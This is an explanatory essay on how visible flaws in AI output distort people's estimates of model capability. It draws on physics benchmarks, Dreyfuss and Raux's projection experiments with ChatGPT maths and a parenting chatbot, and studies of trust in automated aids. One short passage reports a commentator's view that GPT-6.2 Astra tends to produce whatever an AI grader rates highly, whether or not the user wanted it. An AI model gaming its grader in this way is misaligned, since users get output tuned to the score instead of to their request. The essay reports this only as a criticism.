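# How surface flaws in AI output distort human estimates of model capability

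## What surface flaws are and how estimates of capability are measured

Most people judge what an AI system can do by reading its output. That output is evidence of ability, but it also contains silly mistakes, padding, stock phrases and odd formatting, which can make a reader's estimate badly wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert about a day or less. The model solved 46. On one of the four it missed, it took its starting values from a related published paper, although the question supplied different ones. Chandra and colleagues call the model's errors subtle, but a reader who saw only that answer might well conclude that the model had not read the question.

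A surface flaw is a visible defect, such as a silly mistake, padding, a cliché or clumsy formatting, that may be poor evidence of how well the system does the task. Whether a defect is only superficial depends on the task, since a cliché makes a short story worse but does no harm to a client reading a contract summary. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. That weakness matters little to someone who needs a precisely stated calculation done, but it is a failure at the task itself when the request is vague.

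A stylistic tell is a feature of wording or layout that leads readers to think AI made a text. It need not be a defect. A phrase that chatbots often use, for example, suggests that AI wrote the text but does not show whether its argument holds.

Capability means what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well, as distinct from what it did on one occasion. Elicitation is the work of bringing that out through prompting, tools, extra training or feedback, and it can change a model's score greatly. In September 2026, the ARC Prize, an organisation that sets puzzle tests for AI, announced two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the model got 63%, or 99% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the score as 99.9%. The 63%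 was accurate for one setup, but someone who saw only that score would have had a poor estimate of the model's capability. Experiments with fiction by fine-tuned models suggest that extra training can make a similar difference to prose.

Jagged capability is a profile in which a system fails tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find hard. To measure it, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take the model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread). The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the resulting figures. In their worked example, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was about two standard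 deviations above the human average. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, about one standard deviation below. Its index on these two tasks was 1.50, compared with 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The index measures how much a model's lead or deficit relative to people varies across tasks, so a very jagged model can still be very good, and a model that was worse than people by the same margin at everything would score zero.

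AI models make mistakes that most people would avoid, but the kind of mistake may be changing. In September, Bhatia (2026) wrote in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* that models still make basic blunders. The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash became a popular example. Two months later, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) argued in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the jaggedness, or unevenness, of the newest models was no longer about simple errors and had more to do with taste and judgement.

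### Why one bad output is weak evidence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both in terms that apply to machines. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. People generally accept that a student can pass by cheating, without knowing the subject. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers rarely apply the distinction in the other direction, to models that resemble a student who knows the subject but fails.

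A language model can fail a test of an ability it has, for several reasons. The test may also demand something besides that ability. For example, a model that must reply "1" or "2" to say which of two sentences is grammatical often does worse than the same model when researchers check which sentence it rates as more probable. The model may be unable to do enough computation before answering, so that it fails when it has to answer at once but succeeds when it can write out its steps. Or one process inside the network may interfere with another. In small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic, memorised answers kept spoiling the results after the network had formed a general method. Comparisons with people can be unfair too. In one study, people beat models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave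 the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better.

In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues ran every problem twice, once with web search and once without. Without search, Opus 5.5 used the right starting values. On a problem about black holes, two weaker models with web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, copied formulas from a paper that dealt with five dimensions and failed to adapt them to the four in the question. Seen alone, that mistake looks much like Opus's. But without search both models failed the problem again, this time by calculating lengths where it called for areas. With search, Gemini solved 34 of the 50 problems and GLM solved 21, while Opus solved 46. Models of very different ability made similar-looking mistakes, and it took more outputs to tell the models apart.

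A hypothetical example shows how repeated failures change an estimate of capability. Suppose a model's record puts the odds at 10 to 1 that it can do a certain kind of problem, and that a model with the ability still fails one time in five, while a model without it fails nine times in ten. A failure is then 4.5 times as likely from a model that lacks the ability, so each failure divides the odds by 4.5. After one failure, the odds are about 2.2 to 1, and the model is still more likely than not to have the ability. After three failures, the odds are about 1 to 9.

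The divisor also gives a sharper sense of what makes a flaw superficial. If able and unable models use a certain cliché equally often, the divisor is 1, and a hundred clichés leave the odds where they were. (They may still be good evidence on another question, such as whether the model can write without clichés.)

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models four attempts at each question. On the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, after experts had removed flawed questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 78.7% of attempts but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once. So about three in five of its wrong answers were on questions it answered correctly in another attempt.

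The calculation above assumes that the failures are independent, but failures that share a cause provide little more evidence than a single failure. Ansari and colleagues also had physicists audit 152 cases from three other physics tests in which the markers had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. In 148 of them, the question, the answer key or the marking was at fault. Failure across varied problems, prompts and markers is much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than the same failure repeated.

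According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), passing a single test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not rule it out. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), even strong models fell short of the standard for a family of ordering problems as a whole, although they did reasonably well within a limited range of complexity.

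### Four combinations of surface and substance

Since surface and substance can each be good or bad, a reader can meet four situations, and each invites its own error.

| Surface | Substance | Error of judgement it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | Dismissing sound work and underestimating the system |
| Good | Bad | Accepting faulty work and overestimating the system |
| Good | Good | Crediting the polish, and trusting polish the next time |
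| Bad | Bad | Excusing a real limit as a mere slip |

Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model in November 2026, belongs in the top row. Mollick asked it to recreate, as an enjoyable website, a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model covered all 35 major works on the list and annotated the poems from Auden's published criticism. Mollick checked the work with help from other AI systems and found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and when told to make something beautiful, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. A visitor who saw only the game would hardly have guessed at the model's scholarship, or that the same model had, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30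 hours. Each repair took minutes once Mollick complained, but the model noticed none of the problems by itself. Mollick could not always tell whether the cause was a difference in taste, a vague request or a weakness in the AI, which would matter to anyone who plans to leave such a system unsupervised.

The case in the second row is more dangerous for someone who has to approve work, because nothing on the page prompts a closer look. Mowshowitz warns of a similar problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

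When both are good, people reach the right verdict but may draw the wrong lesson from it. The bottom row describes people who discount flaws too readily because they have learned that flaws can mislead. For example, the five-dimensional formulas from GLM 5.3 look like a forgivable slip, but the model failed 29 of the 50 problems.

### How researchers measure estimates

To show that someone underestimates a model, a researcher must measure both what the person thinks the model can do and what it can actually do. The simplest way to learn what the person thinks is to ask, for example, how many of 50 problems they expect the model to solve. Stated beliefs are easy to collect, but participants lose nothing by answering carelessly, and some will use the question to express a general feeling about AI.

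Paid predictions tie participants' pay to the accuracy of their estimates. A common rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under this rule, participants minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. For a participant who thinks success is 70% likely, saying 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while saying 0.5 gives 0.25 and saying 1 gives 0.30.

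Researchers can also measure how much people will pay for the model's help. In one standard design, the participant names a top price, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the participant buys the help at the drawn price if it is no higher than their limit. Because the limit affects whether participants buy but not the price they pay, they gain nothing by understating it. Willingness to pay measures reliance, meaning what people do with a system rather than what they say about it. However, it depends on both how capable people believe the model is and how much they need its help, so an expert who can do the task unaided may bid little for help from an excellent model.

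In a blind comparison, judges choose between outputs without knowing who or what produced them. This removes the effect of an "AI" label, though judges may still guess the source from the style. It also measures only how much judges like a particular text, so researchers have to infer what they believe about the system. Acceptance of work, such as whether an editor prints a piece or a software team merges code, is the measure closest to ordinary life. A refusal has real consequences, but the decision combines correctness, house style and the effort of checking into a single yes or no.

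Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of a system's accuracy matches its real accuracy. Opus 5.5 solved 92% of the physics problems, so someone who expected it to solve 60% underestimated it. Someone who gave every answer a 92% chance of being correct was perfectly calibrated overall but had no idea which four answers were wrong. People who check AI work also need to be able to spot wrong answers, and their average estimate doesn't measure that ability.

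Studies of blind comparison often report preference as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no preference, above 1 means readers preferred the AI text, and below 1 means they preferred the human text. Suppose 100 readers each choose between an AI story and a human one, and 60 pick the AI story. The odds of choosing it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Indifferent readers would split evenly, at odds of 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5. If 60 had picked the human story instead, the ratio would be 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67, an equally strong preference for the human story. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the AI story wins 60% of the time, which is 1.2 times the 50% expected by chance, not 1.5 times. Some analyses instead divide the AI text's odds of winning by the human text's odds, which gives 2.25 for the same votes, so readers need to know which comparison a study makes.

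### Other causes of underestimation

People can underestimate AI even if they have never seen flaws in its writing. Some are thinking of last year's model, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has remarked. Others fail to expect exponential growth. Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner studied this in two experiments with several hundred Americans, which the University of Kansas describes in *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024). Participants tended to underestimate AI because they misjudged how fast repeated doubling adds up. They also resisted the unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Meikle's illustration is a penny doubled 64 times, which comes to about 184 quadrillion dollars, though the university's article mistakenly says more than 184 billion. These errors are about AI's future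 progress, so tidier output would not correct them.

Faulty marking distorts measured ability. One of the marking programs that Ansari and colleagues examined gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal to it. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the experts' review, although the second figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions that remained.

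Chandra and colleagues first concluded that GPT-6 Astra had got several of their 50 physics problems wrong. When they checked with the experts who had supplied those problems, they found that the experts' solutions were wrong and Astra's answers were right. Astra's final score with web search was 49. The one problem it missed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

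## How people judge AI by its mistakes in maths and parenting advice

An adult who cannot take 8 from 15 seems bad at maths in general, but getting a hard equation wrong counts for little because most people would get it wrong too. People tend to judge AI in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. The two economists tested it in three experiments, two with school maths problems and one with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They suggest that people can make the same error about each other. Basic grammar mistakes may well mean that a native speaker had little schooling, but they are much weaker evidence of that in a foreigner.

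### Why an easy mistake counts for more

Dreyfuss and Raux begin with what they call the ability model, an account of how people judge one another. Within a subject such as maths, each person or machine has one level of ability, and each task has one level of difficulty. The observer knows the difficulty but not the ability. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Most modern school tests use models of this kind to turn pupils' answers into scores.

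The model also assumes that some results reveal more than others. As tasks get harder, a weak agent's success rate falls by a larger proportion than a strong agent's, so a success on a hard task is good evidence of high ability. On easy tasks strong agents hardly ever fail and weak ones sometimes do, so a failure there is good evidence of low ability. (In the paper's formula for failures, the inequality points the wrong way and would make failures on hard tasks the more damning. The economists' predictions need the opposite, and so do the usual test-scoring models.)

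A made-up example shows how much more a failure on an easy item can lower an observer's estimate of an agent than a failure on a hard one. Suppose the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong agents pass 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, while weak agents pass 70% and 20%. Strong agents therefore fail 5% of easy items and weak agents 30%, so after one easy failure the chance that the agent is strong is 5 ÷ (5 + 30), or 14%. The failure rates on hard items are 40% and 80%, so after one hard failure the chance is 33%. If difficulty made no difference, and strong agents passed 80% of all items and weak agents 45%, the chance would be 27% after a failure on any item.

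| What the observer sees | Chance the agent is strong, if difficulty matters | Chance the agent is strong, if difficulty makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy item | 14% | 27% |
| Fails a hard item | 33% | 27% |
| Passes an easy item | 58% | 64% |
| Passes a hard item | 75% | 64% |

If an AI's success is unrelated to how hard humans find a task, an observer who assumes otherwise will judge the AI too harshly when it fails an easy task and too leniently when it fails a hard one. They will also be too impressed when it succeeds at a hard task and not impressed enough when it succeeds at an easy one. Projecting human difficulty onto AI can therefore make people overestimate or underestimate it, depending on which results they happen to see.

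The observer's beliefs about ability also shape their predictions. In the example, the observer initially expects the agent to pass a hard item 40% of the time. This estimate falls to 26% after the agent fails an easy item, but only to 33% after it fails a hard one. It rises to 43% after the agent passes an easy item and to 50% after it passes a hard one.

Real observers may project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux write the degree of projection as λ (lambda), a number from 0 to 1:

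perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

At λ = 1 the observer assumes that tasks are exactly as hard for the AI as for people, and at λ = 0 the observer knows which tasks are really hard for the AI. The economists derive the formula by assuming that the observer takes human difficulty as a first guess, gets a vague impression of how hard the task is for the AI, and weights the two by their reliability. The vaguer the impression, the closer λ is to 1. On this account, people project human difficulty onto AI because they know a lot about people and very little about AI.

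### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

The first experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth-grade to high-school level, taken from TIMSS, an international test of pupils' maths and science. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the problems to adults online and defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. Many of the problems were not available online, so ChatGPT is less likely to have memorised the answers.

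ChatGPT's errors had no clear connection with how hard people found the problems. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everyone solved, and no human test-taker had a record like that. The best estimate is that its success rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty, but the standard error was about the same size, so a mild decline is possible but not established.

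Next, the economists asked other people to predict these results. Raux (2023) publicly registered the plan, *Human learning about AI performance*, that December, the month the experiment ran. The plan assigned 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's, and neither group heard about the other. Participants tried ten problems themselves to get a sense of how hard each one was. For each problem, they stated the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got it right, and they earned a little more if they were accurate.

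On average, participants predicted ChatGPT's success rate almost exactly, at 80%. But the same participants overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, and these errors roughly cancelled out in the average. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when its real success rate was around 80% on both. Each extra point of difficulty for humans lowered their estimate by 0.32 percentage points, about three times the best estimate of the real decline.

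For predictions about people, the slope was twice as steep, at about 0.66. The economists suggest that participants thought ChatGPT was very good at maths, which would explain the gap without assuming that they projected only half as much difficulty onto ChatGPT as they saw for people. A gifted person's success rate also falls slowly as school problems get harder. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the slope was 0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT. It seems that many participants pictured ChatGPT as a person who was unusually good at maths.

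The experiment then tested how beliefs change. Each participant estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person would solve one hard problem. They then saw whether ChatGPT or the person had solved a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and revised the estimate. Those in the ChatGPT group also saw a screenshot of its answer, since some of its mistakes were hard to believe.

As the ability model predicts, failing an easy task lowered people's estimates of ChatGPT more than failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task raised them more than succeeding at an easy one. The economists' regressions imply that the gap was about 5 percentage points for failures and about 13 for successes, whereas the two gaps are similar in the made-up example above. The evidence that people over-credit impressive feats is therefore stronger here than the evidence that they over-punish silly mistakes.

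Part of the reason may be that participants always had to predict the AI's performance on a hard problem. Solving another hard problem is impressive, and that problem is also similar to the one being predicted. Failing an easy problem may suggest low ability, but an easy problem is less similar, so some participants may have thought the failure less relevant. If so, an easy mistake could lower people's expectations more for other easy tasks, but this part of the experiment did not measure those expectations.

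### How projection leads to both too little and too much use

Dreyfuss and Raux show that, in theory, experience need not correct these beliefs, because what people learn about an AI depends on what they use it for. In their example, a firm has easy tasks and hard tasks and can give each kind to people or to AI. The firm knows how well people do, but it learns about the AI only from the tasks it gives it, and it fully projects human difficulty onto the AI.

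The economists look for arrangements that would last, in which the firm makes the best choice given its belief about the AI, and that belief fits the results the firm sees as well as any single level of ability can. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It allows for people who learn from evidence but have the wrong model of the world.

Suppose people succeed at 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, and the AI succeeds at 66% of both. A firm should then use the AI only for the hard tasks. But if it does, it sees the AI far outperform people on those tasks and concludes that the AI is much more capable overall. It expects a more capable agent to be better at easy tasks too, so it gives the AI those as well. The AI does 12 percentage points worse than people on the easy tasks but 43 points better on the hard ones. If the firm has to summarise these results as a single level of ability,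 it will still rate the AI above people and keep using it for everything, which the economists call over-adoption.

The same reasoning can lead a firm to reject a useful AI. Suppose now that the AI succeeds at 35% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, which is more than twice the human rate on hard tasks. In the simplest test-scoring model, the estimate of ability depends only on the sum of the two rates, which is 95 for the AI and 101 for people. A firm that tries the AI on everything will therefore judge it less able than people and drop it, even for the hard tasks. The firm then sees no more of the AI's work, so nothing corrects the mistake. This is why using no AI is always a stable outcome in the model, however good the AI is.

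In the economists' analysis, if a firm projects completely, using AI for only one kind of task is never stable, even when it would be the most profitable choice. As AI improves, such a firm adopts it too late, because AI overtakes people at one kind of task while its overall record still looks poor. When the firm finally adopts AI, it uses it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. The same reasoning can therefore lead a firm to underestimate AI at first and overestimate it later.

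In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) also found that people reject useful systems and follow bad ones. Projection is only one possible cause. Some people reject AI because they want to keep control or fear blame for its errors, and some use it to shift blame. In one experiment, people handed the wrong tasks to AI because they could not tell which tasks were hard for themselves. Irlenbusch also describes forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues, in which feedback made people less averse to algorithms. This result is more hopeful than the theory would suggest, but a simple comparison of forecasts does not require people to learn that an AI is better at some tasks than others.

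### A human-like assistant and a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory with the success rates from the first example above. In the main version of the experiment, 117 participants worked through 60 maths problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. They chose whether to give each problem to a person or to the AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they decided who should do another 10 problems of each kind, with more money at stake.

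About half the participants dealt with an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose sample answers appeared on screen as if someone were typing them. The rest dealt with a "black box", which the instructions described without referring to humans. The economists expected Morgan to encourage projection. Both versions had the same success rate.

At the end, 34% of participants in the Morgan group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI for the hard problems and people for the easy ones, and 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group chose this.

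So even with Morgan, most people settled on the arrangement that is unstable under the theory. The theory describes an observer who projects completely, and only a minority of people behaved that way after 60 problems.

The mistake that this experiment encouraged, relying too much on the AI, also did fairly little harm. On the final 20 problems, the best split between people and the AI would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI answered everything and 10.1 if people did. A participant who relied too much on the AI would therefore lose about one correct answer, while one who refused to use it would lose more than four.

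In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who chose AI for everything, but it did not make people more likely to pick the best arrangement. The economists found that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems by school level and ran the experiment again with the 117 participants. The evidence that a black box discourages excessive use is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to better choices.

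The black box may also have sounded less impressive. Participants expected less of it from the start and gave it fewer problems. In an experiment where the most likely error is using the AI too much, low expectations can look like good judgement. However, the gap between the groups stayed at about 20 percentage points when the economists adjusted for participants' initial beliefs, which counts against this explanation. In the Morgan group, people who thought the AI was good at one kind of problem were also more inclined to think it good at the other, as projection predicts. A stronger test would use an AI that people tend to reject too quickly. If the black box works by reducing projection, people should use that AI more when it is presented as a black box.

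Human-like design may also raise trust directly. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment by Xu and colleagues on a truck-sharing platform, where drivers' response rates fell by 11% when a voice chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Vocal fillers such as "um" made the drop smaller, although they are no evidence that a chatbot is more reliable. The experiment with Morgan suggests that a human-like appearance can also change which tasks people expect an AI to do well.

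Dreyfuss still listed the research as a working paper in May 2026, with an extended abstract at a 2025 conference and no journal version. The abstract in that listing omits, without explanation, a sentence from the February 2025 version about how human-like design can backfire.

### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, the parenting website that the economist Emily Oster created. Dewey compares each question with a stock of prepared ones and, if the closest match is close enough, shows its stored answer instead of writing a new one. ParentData staff have checked the stored answers, so when Dewey fails, the parent usually gets good advice about a different question.

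Dreyfuss and Raux wanted to compare wrong answers that were equally useless but not equally reasonable. They labelled about 2,200 real conversations and found around 40 pairs in which two users asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. Parents then rated how useful each answer was. Separately, parents estimated the chance that a reasonable person would have misunderstood the question in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux kept five pairs in which the two answers were about equally useless but one was much less reasonable. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on whether to install it in the front or the back of the car. A less reasonable answer would discuss brands of baby food.

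The experiment had 905 participants, who were all parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Everyone saw the same three good answers, followed by two bad ones. The bad answers came from two pairs, and one group saw the more reasonable answer from each pair while the other saw the stranger one. After each answer, participants estimated how often the chatbot would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it.

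Both groups lost confidence after the bad answers, but confidence fell 80% more among those who saw the strange ones, and trust fell 75% more. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a library of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. In the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked the chatbot a question. These were about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is much better evidence than the later use. The economists identified users by their internet addresses, so they would have missed anyone who came back on a different connection.

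Irlenbusch's survey includes a similar result about a program's reasons rather than its errors. In an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, a program classified film reviews and highlighted the keywords behind its decisions. The highlighting could reduce people's trust when the program's logic seemed unintuitive.

### Whether a strange error is informative

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strangeness of Dewey's errors is weak evidence of its quality. Dewey always shows the stored answer closest by its own measure of similarity, and users find most of its answers very useful. In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux explained that a chatbot can respond differently to two wordings of a question that look equivalent to a person. A system that is right most of the time can therefore make a mistake that no human adviser would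 make.

This does not quite show that users were wrong to react as they did. A parent who has seen five answers is still trying to work out how accurate Dewey is. If chatbots with worse matching make both more errors and stranger ones, then a reply about baby food is evidence of a worse chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to compare many chatbots and check whether the ones with the strangest errors are also the least accurate, but the experiment had only one chatbot.

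The maths experiment has the same gap. ChatGPT 3.5 failed easy and hard problems at about the same rate, so the difficulty of a problem for humans was a poor guide to whether that model would fail it. But someone who sees an unfamiliar AI fail an easy problem also wants to know whether the model is strong or weak, and what the failure indicates about that depends on how failure rates differ between models. If strong models fail 5% of problems at every level and weak ones fail 20%, an easy failure is no worse a sign than a hard one. If strong models have almost stopped making easy mistakes but still fail some hard problems, an easy failure is a worse sign, and projecting human difficulty onto the AI gives roughly the right answer.

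The economists do not call projection an error, because someone who knows little about a system may sensibly start from how people perform. The alternative is to ignore human difficulty and learn about the AI one task at a time. This avoids the wrong assumption but could take much longer, and a useful system might go unused in the meantime.

An error can lower trust a lot without doing much harm. A parent who asks about car seats will see at once that an answer about baby food is useless. Advice on where to install the seat, when that wasn't the question, is easier to mistake for a proper answer, and the economists had to warn their raters that some of the useless answers looked useful at a glance. The errors that most reduced trust in Dewey may well have been the ones that users could most easily ignore.

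People often rate a model's answers during training, and Raux suggested to Zaino that this process should give extra weight to the mistakes that do most damage to users' trust. This would probably make people more willing to use good systems. But if developers removed the strange errors and left the plausible ones, users would trust the system more and have fewer warnings when it was wrong. The change would help only if accuracy improved along with trust, or if users had been too distrustful to begin with.

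### An old model and a narrow test

ChatGPT 3.5 is far behind current models, some of which solve research problems in physics. A current model would probably get nearly all of the 414 school problems right. Anyone who still expected it to solve 65% of the hardest ones would badly underestimate it, and would have much less room to overestimate it on the easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux say they chose ChatGPT 3.5 as an illustration, not as a guide to the best AI. Their main claim is about people, but many users have had years of practice with chatbots since the participants made their predictions in 2023 and 2024.

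Multiple-choice maths also leaves out much of what people normally see in AI output. The economists counted each answer as right or wrong and ignored the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess was a success. Padding, clichés and awkward formatting had little chance to affect anyone's judgement, so the results are evidence about easy mistakes but provide little evidence about style. The parenting experiment is closer to ordinary use, but Dewey retrieves prepared answers. A chatbot that writes its own can make other mistakes, such as inventing a fact in an otherwise good reply.

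The maths experiments also don't show how far a mistake in one subject affects expectations in another. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that people carry their beliefs about a model from maths to physics but not from maths to literature. People may also change their estimate of an AI without changing how much they rely on it. In a 2026 experiment with diagrams, mistakes on easy tasks reduced people's reliance on the AI no more than other mistakes did.

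## A diagram experiment in which easy mistakes cost no extra reliance

By 2026, experiments going back two decades had found that people lose trust in automated aids after watching them make mistakes, and in some of them easy mistakes reduced trust the most. Researchers therefore had good reason to expect that people would be less willing to use an AI after seeing it fail at something easy than after seeing it fail at something hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with an AI tool that draws diagrams and found no significant difference, though their experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

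### Earlier experiments on errors and trust

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid helped them decide. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions of it. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

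In 2006 Madhavan and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants searched for targets with the help of an aid, and varied how easy the trials it failed on were. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones. Participants who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. This is the closest precedent for the diagram experiment, because the easy errors changed people's behavior as well as their trust.

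*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known work on seeing machines fail. It gave that name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. In three of its five studies, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before the main task, participants saw feedback on the model's forecasts, a human's, both or neither. They then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. The studies did not vary how easy the errors were.

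Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it beat the humans in every study. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. On the airline task, the human forecasts were off by nearly twice as much as the model's.

In these studies, people sometimes made worse choices even as their beliefs became more accurate. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen only the model's results expected about 15, closer to the true figure of 6, but were more likely to bet on the worse forecaster. Most people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Logg (2019) points out that other researchers have cited the paper as evidence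 of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, did vary the difficulty. They took 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket and labelled each with one of the two products. Participants judged every label and then estimated how many were correct. In three versions of the task, with 45 participants each, eight labels were wrong, so the labels were 73% accurate. Participants' average estimate was 66% when the wrong labels were on easy sentences, such as one that mentions pockets and a hood, 73% when they were on difficult sentences, and 78% when they were on sentences that could equally well describe either product.

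The detailed figures suggest that participants' estimate was low when the errors were on easy sentences because they noticed those errors and imagined a few more. There is no sign that they penalized an easy error more heavily once they had noticed it. Participants got no feedback, so they had to spot the errors themselves. When only two of the ten labels on the ambiguous sentences were right, they accepted 67% of those labels, so they missed most of the errors. When the errors were on easy sentences, they caught nearly all of them and also rejected about three correct labels on the harder sentences. Altogether they accepted 64% of the labels in that version and later estimated that 66% were correct.

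Papenmeier and colleagues measured the difficulty of the sentences beforehand, with a separate group of people, and did not tell participants which ones were hard. Anthis and colleagues incorrectly cite this experiment as one in which the tasks were "described as" easy or difficult.

### Bidding for the use of an AI tool

Anthis and colleagues preregistered their experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The final sample was 577 US adults. In the demonstration phase, participants saw the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch and a text prompt that a hypothetical person had written to reproduce it. They guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents for each correct guess, and then saw the result. At the end, they saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

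The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, arranged either in a line or with one complication, such as a fork. "Easy" means that a person could draw the diagram quickly. The researchers had the tool make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones, which made six conditions. The ten tasks ran from simplest to most complex or the reverse, to help participants see the pattern of errors.

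In the second phase, participants saw eight sketches and bid for the chance to have the tool reproduce each one, this time from a prompt they wrote themselves. The bids used the random-price design described earlier (the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method), and each successful diagram earned the participant 50 cents. Participants did not see how their diagrams turned out until the end of the study, so they could not learn from the results as they went.

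Suppose a participant thinks they have a 60% chance of succeeding and winning 50 cents. That chance is worth 30 cents on average. If they bid 30 cents and the price is 20, they pay 20 and gain 10 cents on average. If they bid 40, they could have to pay a price of 35 and lose money on average, while a bid of 20 would make them miss a profitable price of 25. A risk-neutral participant, who cares only about average winnings, should therefore bid exactly what the chance is worth to them.

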